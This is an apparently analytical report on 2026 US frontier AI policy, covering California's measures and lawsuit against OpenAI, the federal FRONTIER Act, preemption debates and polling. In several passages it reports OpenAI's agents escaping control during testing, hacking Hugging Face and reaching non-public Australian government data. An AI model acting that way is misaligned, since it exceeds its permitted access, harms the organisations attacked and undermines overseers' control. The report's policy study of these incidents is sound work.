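The request may also suit OpenAI commercially. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Fortune (2026) that the request could force OpenAI's rivals to spend much more on safety staff and monitoring, which would hurt smaller developers most. OpenAI had already paid for new safeguards, which it said caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". SB 53's heaviest duties currently fall only on large developers, few of which would struggle to monitor their own training runs. Kimura's concern would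 become serious if California extended the new duties to small companies.

OpenAI also made its request in the last days of California's legislative session, which left little time to amend the law. Then, on September 9, it endorsed four bills that were awaiting Newsom's signature, according to Nair (2026). Endorsing particular bills is riskier for a company than asking for better rules in general, because the governor may sign them.

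### California's measures after the incident

The two most relevant of those bills were SB 813, which Nair describes as requiring independent assessments of AI risks, and AB 1405, which sets standards for AI auditors. By early October, Newsom had signed two bills to strengthen AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The article did not name the bills, but SB 813 and AB 1405 fit the description.

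SB 53 lets developers decide how much outside scrutiny to accept. SB 813 would take away part of that freedom, and AB 1405 would make it harder to hire an incompetent or friendly auditor. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows why this matters. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine what its agents had done, but limited them to 18 days of activity even though it had detected irregular behaviour in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to assess how well its safeguards or its response had worked. Their report gave the public a great deal of information about the agents but very little about the company's mistakes.

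As Nair describes them, the bills deal with assessment and auditing, so they would not close the gap in SB 53's incident reporting.

Newsom also signed an executive order to speed up the state's oversight of AI. Among other things, it calls for research into a "kill switch" for agents that escape control. Unlike the bill he vetoed in 2024, the order does not require companies to be able to shut their models down. The next governor, who will take office in January 2027, could cancel it without the legislature's approval.

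### The attorneys general

In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, joined attorneys general from both parties in urging Congress to regulate large AI models and their developers immediately. According to the California Attorney General's Office, their letter cited the recent cyber incidents and warnings from people inside the industry. In 2025, large bipartisan groups of attorneys general had written to Congress to defend state AI laws. The new letter is consistent with the earlier ones, because those objected to banning state laws without putting anything in their place.

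In 2025, Republicans who defended state laws mostly talked about children, deepfakes and consumers. The new letter instead dealt with models that break into computer systems, which is much closer to the subject of SB 53. The signatories gave up very little by signing it, though the Republicans among them were asking for something their own president did not want.

About fifteen Republican attorneys general, led by Brenna Bird of Iowa, also acted on their own, formally telling OpenAI to preserve its evidence about the attack (Park, 2026). They included the attorneys general of Texas, Florida and Utah. Lawyers usually send such a demand when they may sue later, so it suggests a little more commitment than a letter to Congress. Bonta went further, announcing a formal investigation in September and serving OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month.

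### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. In his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he accused the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, and of misleading the public about this. It was the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. Several states, including Florida in June, had already sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users.

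The complaint covers more than Hugging Face. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). These may not all have been successful attacks on other organisations. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June.

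OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that every major AI laboratory had identified the same problem and that the lawsuit singled out OpenAI. He also said the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

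Press accounts of the complaint describe two legal claims, neither of them under SB 53. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is public nuisance, an old doctrine against conduct that unreasonably harms a community or a large number of people. Bonta argues that the danger from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. California courts have accepted nuisance claims against whole industries, most notably the makers of lead paint, but applying the doctrine to AI testing is new.

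The Unfair Competition Law covers any unlawful business practice, so the state could in principle use a breach of SB 53 to support its first claim. No news report indicates that it has done so.

Bonta had good reasons to prefer the older laws. Running a dangerous test in a badly isolated environment violates SB 53 only if the company's framework promised better isolation, and the state had already said that OpenAI did not have to file an incident report. SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but OpenAI could reply that its statements about test security were not about catastrophic risk, or that it had made them in good faith.

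The remedies also differ. Under SB 53, the state can mainly seek fines, but in this case Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. He is also asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents once against each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, less than half of what SB 53 allows for a single violation. If it counted every user OpenAI had misled, the total could be very large.

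California could thus act against a frontier developer without SB 53, its frontier AI law, which seems to have helped very little when a developer lost control of its models. But the case shows why a better reporting law would be useful. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, in a passage of the complaint quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). If SB 53 had required reports of near misses, his office might have known about many of the incidents months earlier.

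The choice of laws also matters for preemption. The White House's March framework would stop states from regulating AI development but let them keep general laws against fraud. If Congress adopted it, SB 53 would lose most of its force, while Bonta's claim that OpenAI misled the public would probably survive. His request for an order changing how OpenAI tests its models would be more vulnerable, because the company could argue that the order regulates development.

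Suing OpenAI was a serious step for a Californian politician. The state attracted $366 billion of AI venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Attorney General Bonta had also approved OpenAI's restructuring into a for-profit company a year earlier, in return for security commitments, so the lawsuit invited questions about his own judgment. But months of alarming disclosures had probably made OpenAI a popular target. For a foreign observer, the suit is strong evidence that Bonta objects to reckless testing, and somewhat weaker evidence that he fears a catastrophe.

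## 2026 in Washington: from blocking state laws to borrowing from them

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to block state AI laws without replacing them. In June 2026, two members of the House proposed that states give up their frontier laws in exchange for Congress making most of the duties in those laws federal. Congress had not passed any version by early December. By then, Democrats had won majorities in both chambers, and the proposal's Democratic author no longer wanted the states to give up so much.

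### The June draft

On June 4, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in artificial intelligence, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. They wanted comments before introducing it as a bill. Roll Call (2026) reported that two other Republicans and two other Democrats joined them.

Obernolte and Trahan's proposal would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still have regulated how people and companies use a model after its release, and enforced general laws on subjects such as privacy and civil rights. The White House's March framework had made a similar distinction between development and use, but it offered almost nothing to replace the state laws on development, whereas this proposal included a federal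 version of them.

*Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the draft would "federalize". California would also have lost a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another that requires large AI companies to watermark the images, audio and video their systems generate.

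Large developers would still have had to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and, as in California, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The sponsors added audits every six months by private "independent verification organizations". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department body that tests AI models, would have licensed these auditors, and its authorised budget would have risen to $100 million a year from the $15 million it currently receives.

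State attorneys general could have seen the confidential reports and sued companies under the federal law. Trahan's office said this would keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure". Otherwise, a president who disliked the law could have made it useless by telling the Justice Department not to enforce it.

The draft was so broad that as many as eight House committees would have had to consider it, so its drafters split it up. In July, the Science Committee passed eleven bills on subjects such as research and training, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The rules for frontier developers went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors introduced on July 23 (LegiScan, 2026, *US HB9925*).

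### What the FRONTIER Act took from the states

The text of the bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), follows the state laws closely, in places almost word for word.

| Definition or duty in the FRONTIER Act | Closest state law | What the sponsors changed |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model took more than 10^26 operations to train | California, New York and Illinois | Nothing |
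| Catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage | California and New York | Added help with cyber weapons |
| Large developers publish a safety framework and follow it | California and New York | A federal official sets minimum requirements |
| Developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | New York and Illinois | Theft of model weights and loss of control count even if nobody is hurt |
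| Large developers regularly summarise the risks of using models internally | California and New York | The summaries go to the Commerce Department |
| Large developers register and name their major owners | New York and Illinois | Penalty of $10,000 a day, against New York's $1,000 |
| Outside auditors check whether large developers follow their frameworks | Illinois | Different size thresholds |
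| Fines of up to $1 million per violation | California | Each day counts as a separate violation |

Two of these changes would fix weaknesses in the state laws. SB 53 lets a company comply with a vague framework, whereas the FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could require every framework to meet a minimum standard. The bill would also require companies to report near misses. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack as a "loss of control", though the bill does not define that term. The June draft had already dropped the requirement that someone be harmed, so the attack did not prompt this change.

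The sponsors also replaced the states' $500 million revenue test. A developer would count as large if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. This would cover a well-funded laboratory that sells very little. The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds and the computing threshold, but not lower them. If much smaller models became dangerous, as Newsom warned they might in his 2024 veto message, Congress would have to change the law.

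Two parts of the bill go beyond any of the enacted state laws. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verification organisation, which would report at least every six months. The organisation would judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, whereas an ordinary compliance auditor checks only whether the company did what it promised.

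The Secretary of Commerce could also order a developer to stop training, releasing or internally using a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding that the danger continued. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of $10 million a day, and individuals who willfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years. The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on those grounds.

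### How much state law Section 9(b) would displace

Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding third-party audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

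The word "new" could mean any duty that the federal act doesn't contain, or only duties that states create after Congress acts. California would argue for the second meaning, since SB 53 predates the federal act. A company could cite the sponsors' summary to argue against that reading, although courts give more weight to a statute's text than to a summary from a member's office.

Compared with the June draft, Section 9(b) covers fewer laws but has no expiry date. California's law on training data would probably survive because it has little to do with catastrophic risk. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive too, because they fall outside the three areas. The bill also preserves general laws that do not target AI developers, so Attorney General Bonta could probably continue his lawsuit against OpenAI. But some of the wording is very broad. The clause on incident reporting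 covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", which could stop a state from requiring the developer of a medical model to report that the model gave patients dangerous advice.

### The objections and the sponsors' reply

Unions, consumer groups and a House Democratic commission on AI rejected the June draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The commission's co-chairs said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). One of them, Ted Lieu of California, had led an earlier bipartisan task force on AI with Obernolte, so they disagreed about more than whether AI needed federal rules. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, criticized the preemption clause, while two technology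 trade associations supported the draft.

A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote on June 16 to oppose the three-year freeze. They expected technology companies to "weaponize" it in court against other state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Their fear was reasonable, because a single law can regulate both development and use. For example, if a state required chatbots to refuse to discuss methods of suicide with children, a company could argue that it would have to retrain its model to comply.

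Trahan answered her critics in an interview with Hendrix, saying, "I will preempt, but only if we're setting the strongest possible federal standard." In her view, a single standard makes sense for building a model, but states should keep their authority where AI affects people directly, as in housing, hiring and health care. She also relied heavily on the draft's three-year limit, which would force Congress to review the law. Congress never had to review Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

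Six weeks later, the FRONTIER Act had no such limit, so Trahan's argument about forcing Congress to return no longer applied. The sponsors had narrowed the preemption clause in the meantime, which answered part of the criticism.

In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the group's president, Brad Carson, objected to the missing time limit and to the order in which the provisions would take effect. State laws would lose their force at once, but developers would have up to a year to publish federal safety frameworks. Assessments by licensed organisations would take longer still, because the government would first have to write rules for a new industry and license the assessors. During that time, the largest developers could have fewer duties than they have now. Congress could fix this easily by delaying preemption until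 the federal duties begin.

Americans for Responsible Innovation also complained that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, although the June draft had protected them from retaliation. Carson added that developers would still decide for themselves whether to release a dangerous model. This second complaint is a good argument for a stronger federal law, but not for keeping the state laws, since California and New York also leave that decision to developers.

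Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, defended it by calling the situation "a four-alarm fire" and saying Congress needed something that could pass and get the president's signature, according to a press release from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte. That signature was far from certain. The White House had been sceptical of strict requirements for companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

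The bill's three Republican sponsors may have accepted audits and emergency orders because they worried about catastrophe, or because they could not get preemption otherwise. Their support is weaker evidence that they were worried than it would be if the bill had left state laws alone. Trahan had the opposite motive for compromise, since she needed Republican votes in a Republican House.

### Trahan's proposal for a floor

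On November 19, just over two weeks after Democrats won the House and Senate, Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption". According to Broadband Breakfast, this would leave stricter state laws in force. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

The new version would also require more incident reporting. Developers would face disclosure and audit duties if they practised "recursive self-improvement", using AI to create better AI with people doing little of the work. Politico reported, according to Lau and colleagues, that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan was considering going ahead without him. The timing suggests that she had accepted a ceiling in July to win Republican support and no longer expected to need as much of it.

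A floor would do much less for companies that want one set of rules, since Illinois or California could still add to it. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, who leads the trade association CCIA, said on December 1 that the priority was a "harmonized national approach", not preemption for its own sake. At the same event, Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Companies would have a common standard, and courts could settle any direct conflicts. If Congress did this well, states would have little reason to add more, and the choice between a floor and a ceiling would matter less.

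Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose frontier bill the White House had helped stop, was also on the panel. He opposed broad preemption and said that "three years is a lifetime in AI", but he was willing to let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Even some defenders of state laws may therefore see them partly as a substitute for a missing federal law.

### What each version would do to Illinois's audits

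The effect of these proposals depends on a developer's size. Suppose one company is as big as OpenAI, and a smaller one has trained a frontier model, had $600 million in revenue last year, and spent $900 million on AI development over the past three years. Illinois requires independent audits of both because both exceed the $500 million threshold for a large developer.

| Version | Company as big as OpenAI | Smaller company |
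|---|---|---|
| Illinois's SB 315 alone | State-required audit | State-required audit |
| June draft | Federal audit every six months, with Illinois's duty suspended for three years | The same |
| FRONTIER Act, Section 9(b) | Yearly federal audit and six-monthly assessments, with Illinois's duty blocked indefinitely | No required audit |
| FRONTIER Act with a floor | Federal checks, plus any stricter part of Illinois's duty | State-required audit |

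The June draft would have preempted Illinois's law for three years but let the state's attorney general enforce the federal audits. If Congress did not renew the preemption clause, the duty under Illinois law would have come back into force. For both companies, this arrangement would probably have improved on Illinois's law, apart from any delay before the federal audits began.

Under Section 9(b), the bigger of the two companies would face closer scrutiny than Illinois requires, because a licensed organisation would assess the quality of its safeguards. The smaller one would fall just short of the bill's $1 billion spending test, so no federal rule would require it to hire an auditor. Illinois could not require one either, even though it had decided that a company of this size needed auditing.

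A floor would let Illinois fill that gap, since an audit is clearly more protective than no audit. The bigger company is a harder case. If Illinois wanted auditors to check something the federal assessment did not cover, the state could argue that its rule was more protective, and the company could reply that a second set of auditors would only add cost. A court might reach different answers depending on whether it compared the two laws as a whole or one duty at a time. The revised bill will need to specify which method applies and who decides.

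### The administration's voluntary measures

The executive branch was also moving toward some oversight of frontier models, but without imposing legal duties on developers. In May the White House considered vetting models before their release. The president's order of June 2 set up a voluntary system under which some developers can let federal agencies examine a model for security risks before release. Mitchell's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* reports that the order asks these companies to give the government 30 days for the review. Federal agencies must follow the order, but a company can refuse to take part. The testing agreements developers have made with the Commerce Department since 2024 are also voluntary.

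Officials could not blame the states for the Hugging Face attack in July, so it tested the administration's attitude. On September 29, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company.

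Outside auditing was also Illinois's main addition to California's law, so the president was now asking companies to accept something his administration did not want states to require. He called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is not legally enforceable. A company that publicly promised to hire an auditor and then did not might still be sued for deceiving customers, under the same kind of general law that California used against OpenAI.

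On October 4, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. Choosing an intelligence chief suggests that the White House sees advanced AI partly as a security problem. But the appointment imposed no duties on developers, and the president can replace an appointee at any time.

Trump's public statements suggested the opposite. In the week of the accord, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and promised never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News and the Associated Press. These statements aren't binding either, but Trump would have to sign any law that slows development.

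The evidence suggests that the administration was somewhat more concerned than it had appeared in the spring. It had begun to want some of the information and outside checks that state laws provide, but it still let companies refuse them. A bill with enforceable duties would test that concern much better, because the president would have to sign or veto it.

### The midterm election

On November 3, Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. They will take control of both chambers in January 2027. Exit polls suggested that AI influenced many voters.

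The clearest change is that a Democratic Speaker will decide what the House votes on from January. In September, 107 House Democrats asked the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. From January, Republicans will need Democratic help to pass a ceiling or a moratorium. Any bill that has not passed by then will expire, so Trahan or Obernolte would have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act.

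Democrats will still need Republican votes to make law. The 56 Senate Democrats would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes required for most bills. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Four Republican senators might support a bill that resembled the FRONTIER Act, but an override looks very unlikely without a new disaster.

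Several Democrats want to go further than Trahan. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban the release of "superintelligence" and pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047 in 2024, co-sponsored the proposal. Lieu plans to promote a bill requiring companies to be able to shut down their AI systems, much as SB 1047 would have. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won Nancy Pelosi's former San Francisco House seat and wants federal rules with independently verified safety standards and whistleblower protections.

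Even with these plans, no single bill has majority support. Democrats also disagree about whether to create a special House committee on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected Speaker, has not ruled one out, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own authority.

In November, House members of both parties also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran. More than two dozen members have joined. They plan to help write bills and to investigate quickly when an AI system malfunctions, using their contacts in industry and the intelligence community. A caucus is informal and can't pass bills or issue subpoenas, so a politician risks little by joining one.

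House Republican leaders tried to use the 2025 defence bill to block state AI laws. In late 2026, the main bipartisan push to add AI provisions to that year's defence bill was for restrictions on chip exports. Johnson and Jeffries both supported adding them, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. By the end of November, Broadband Breakfast expected the preemption question to move to the new House in January.

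### Why Washington no longer sends one message

For most of 2025, a foreign government could assume that the White House and the Republican leaders of Congress had roughly the same position on AI. They wanted to block state laws and had no federal rules to replace them, although many in their own party disagreed. By December 2026, the president, the outgoing Congress and the incoming one had different positions, and each could block some of what the others wanted.

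The president controls diplomacy, including the AI dialogue with China, and can veto bills. Congress can investigate companies, set CAISI's funding and refuse to override state laws. The foreign analyst in the worked example therefore needs a third hypothesis, about whether Congress is concerned, and should update it on different evidence. If the House passes a frontier safety bill in 2027, she will learn something about the House but almost nothing about the president. She would learn much more about him from whether he signs or vetoes the bill.

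As with SB 1047, she should also give less weight to votes that members cast expecting a veto. Spending decisions could be more informative, because if Congress raised CAISI's budget to several times its current size, it would be using money that members could have spent on something more popular.

If Democrats insist on a federal floor and the White House insists on a federal ceiling, Congress will probably pass neither, and SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 will stay in force. The states' supporters can therefore reject a weak federal law and still keep the state laws, while companies that want uniform rules have more reason to accept strict ones.

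## Whose concern the state laws express

While Congress is deadlocked, the laws of California, New York and Illinois remain the main American statutes on catastrophic risk from AI. The concern behind them could come from voters, the legislators who wrote them, the advocacy groups that promoted them, the governors and attorneys general who sign and enforce them, or the developers. A foreign government should draw a different lesson in each case. Worried voters will still be there after the current governors and legislators leave office, but a company may want a law for commercial reasons.

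### Voters

If the laws mainly expressed voters' concern, most people would want AI regulated, catastrophic risk would be among their biggest worries, and states would legislate most on the subjects that worried people most. The first is clearly true, but the other two mostly are not.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that 65 percent of Americans think the government has done "too little" to regulate AI, with 77 percent among Democrats and 53 percent among Republicans. The center surveyed 1,330 adults between February 17 and March 20, who could also answer "too much" or "about the right amount". When it asked 1,320 adults the same question between June 16 and July 19, 68 percent chose "too little", with 58 percent among Republicans, according to the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The overall rise is small enough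 to be chance, but Republicans had evidently not turned against regulation in the months after President Trump's order against state AI laws.

The demand for regulation also predates that order. Public Citizen's list of polls includes a September 2024 YouGov survey in which 72 percent of Americans, including two-thirds of Trump's supporters, wanted more regulation of the AI industry.

None of these questions named a particular danger. A parent worried about chatbots and a biologist worried about engineered viruses could both answer "too little". A poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos separated the dangers, asking 2,545 adults between October 9 and 13, 2026 about several possible consequences of AI's growth (some questions went to half the sample). The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports the share who saw a "high risk" of each:

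| Possible consequence | Share who see a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| The loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make decisions without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

A third of the public sees a high risk of extinction, which is a large share but far smaller than the share who worry about jobs. The parties also differ more on extinction, with 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans seeing a high risk. But concern about extinction is a poor measure of concern about the much smaller disasters that the state laws cover. The question about hacking is closer, though most hacking would not meet the laws' definition.

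Other polls from that autumn found wide concern about losing control of AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use models to harm others. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October Associated Press-NORC poll in which about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many wanted it to protect workers, so the question does not show which goal they would put first.

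These two polls are the best evidence that voters share the concern behind the frontier laws. But they came after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face and company leaders had called for a slowdown, so they can't explain why California passed SB 53 a year earlier.

Before those events, the public worried mainly about AI's effects on everyday life. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's likely effects in 13 areas during 2026, none of which was mass casualties or loss of control. People were most pessimistic about personal privacy (69 percent expected a negative effect), children's safety online (61 percent) and jobs (58 percent). State legislatures responded to some of these worries, and in 2026 they passed far more laws on chatbots and data centers than on frontier models.

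### What the midterm exit polls measured

In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choices. Lau and colleagues take this as an apparent mandate to address AI policy. That is hard to judge because the poll asked about AI and data centers together, so a voter who disliked a planned data center and had never heard of SB 53 could answer yes.

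CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters in its exit poll, though not the most important issue. Voters seem to call many things a major factor, and roughly nine in ten said the same of government corruption. When voters had to pick one issue from a list, they chose the economy most often, followed by the state of democracy (CBS News, 2026).

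Opposition to data centers can also grow without people changing their views on regulating AI. Between the two Annenberg surveys, the share who opposed a new data center in their area rose from 49 to 61 percent, while the share who wanted more regulation barely changed. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* describes them as a convenient proxy for wider debates, including resentment of billionaires and of the low taxes some technology companies pay. The election gave politicians a good reason to be tougher on the industry but very little information about catastrophic risk.

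### Whether voters want the states to be in charge

Polls on preemption give very different results depending on the choice they offer. In November 2025, YouGov polled voters for the Institute for Family Studies, a critic of preemption. The institute's *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1* reports that 57 percent opposed Congress using a defence spending bill to "block states from regulating artificial intelligence". That same month, the trade group TechNet, which supports a national standard, commissioned a Morning Consult poll that seemed to show the opposite. In TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), 71 percent preferred a single national policy to "50 individual states mandating their own development policies around artificial intelligence".

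Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* offered more options and found no favourite.

| Poll | Sample and dates | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies | American voters, November 2025 | Whether Congress should block state regulation through a defence bill | 57% opposed, 19% in favour, 24% unsure |
| TechNet | 1,978 registered voters, November 22–24, 2025 | One national policy or 50 state policies | 71% national, 29% state |
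| Fox News | 1,001 registered voters, December 12–15, 2025 | Who should oversee AI | Industry 28%, states 26%, Congress 24%, president 11% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,330 adults, February 17–March 20, 2026 | Whether federal or state governments should take the lead | Federal 52%, state 15%, unsure 33% |

Both November polls favoured their sponsors' positions. The first did not mention any federal rule that might replace the state laws. TechNet asked about China winning the AI race before asking about state policies, and offered no "unsure" option on the main question. The two results are still compatible, since a voter can want one national rule and object to Congress removing state rules before there is one. In TechNet's own poll, 70 percent agreed that national standards could still let states address their residents' concerns, a position closer to a federal floor than to the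 moratorium Congress rejected.

In the institute's figures, 43 percent of Trump voters opposed preemption, 25 percent favoured it and 32 percent were unsure. Among Harris voters, 70 percent opposed it. The institute described this as "majorities across parties" against preemption, but opposition among Trump voters fell short of a majority.

Democrats, whose politicians wrote the state laws, were the most likely to want the federal government to lead (57 percent, compared with 47 percent of Republicans, in the Annenberg survey). But Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found in February that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. Their support for state laws could weaken if a Democrat won the White House.

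### Legislators and their votes

The laws would seem to come from legislators' own concern if the bills' authors persisted after a defeat and talked openly about disasters, and if members of both parties voted yes even when their leaders disliked the bill.

The bills' sponsors pass this test fairly easily. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Scott Wiener tried again with SB 53. New York's sponsors wrote a bill much closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53, which Newsom later signed. Daniel Didech, the House sponsor in Illinois, said his bill addressed "the most catastrophic risks that advanced AI systems pose to public safety", according to Capitol News Illinois. All of these sponsors are Democrats. The closest Republican equivalent is Doug Fiefia, whose bill in Utah failed under White House pressure.

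The votes say less about everyone else. The party figures below combine the recorded votes with the number of seats each party held.

| Bill | Chamber | Vote | Republican position |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, early text | California Senate, May 2025 | 37–0 | All ten in favour |
| SB 53, final text | California Assembly, September 2025 | About 59–7 | At least two in favour, at most seven against |
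| SB 53, final text | California Senate, September 2025 | 29–8 | Probably most against |
| SB 315 | Illinois House, May 2026 | 110–0 | At least 32 in favour |
| SB 315 | Illinois Senate, May 2026 | 52–5 | At least 12 in favour |

The California Senate's unanimous vote was on an earlier version of SB 53, although the California Legislature (2025) lists it in the official analysis of the final bill. The earlier version was titled "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers", as FastDemocracy's *SB 53* (2025) shows, and dealt with a public computing cluster and protection for employees. Only three senators missed that vote, so at least five of the eight who opposed the final bill had voted for the earlier version. They may have liked the whistleblower protections and disliked the new duties for companies.

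The official analysis gives the final Assembly vote as 45 to 7, but that was an early count, made before the full roll call was available. FastDemocracy (2025) later recorded only 14 of the 80 members as not voting, which implies about 59 votes in favour. The supporters included the Republicans Jeff Gonzalez and Natasha Johnson. Even if all seven votes against came from Republicans, 13 of the party's 20 members either supported the bill or did not vote, so Republicans in the Assembly put up little resistance.

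New York's votes are harder to break down by party, but two Republican senators co-sponsored the RAISE Act. Both supported the stricter June 2025 text, which Governor Hochul later weakened.

Illinois provides the best evidence of Republican support. Its House passed SB 315 by 110 to 0 and its Senate by 52 to 5, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Illinois Clears Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2026). Two months earlier, the White House had asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, so Republicans had an easy reason to vote no.

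But Democrats hold large majorities in Illinois, and Republicans could not have stopped the bill. Republicans also won concessions for their cooperation. Their leader in the Senate, John Curran, complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from serving as an auditor. Legislators then set rules on who could carry out audits and delayed the audits until 2028, partly at the request of Senate Republicans, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. The votes still suggest that many state Republicans find a frontier law acceptable. But no Republican legislature has passed one against the president's wishes, which would be much stronger evidence.

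### The money spent on Alex Bores

Alex Bores, the Assembly member who led the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. His campaign is the clearest example of how sponsoring a frontier AI law could hurt a legislator, and it also shows how sponsorship could help one.

Leading the Future, the super PAC that had targeted Alex Bores over AI, spent more than $8 million against him, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. He was the only candidate it had opposed by the June primary. Its advertisements attacked him for his past job at the data company Palantir, not for the RAISE Act. A Greek news report, hashmag.gr's *Ο πόλεμος μεσολάβησης των 27 εκατομμυρίων δολαρίων για τον Άλεξ Μπόρες* (2026), described Leading the Future as a $100 million fund.

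Groups that support AI safety rules spent more than $19 million on his side. Over $13 million came from the Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of a network that Anthropic funds indirectly. Another $3.3 million came from a group funded by the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen, and $2.5 million from one backed by AI workers and people connected to the AI safety movement. Employees of AI companies also gave more than $450,000 directly to his campaign.

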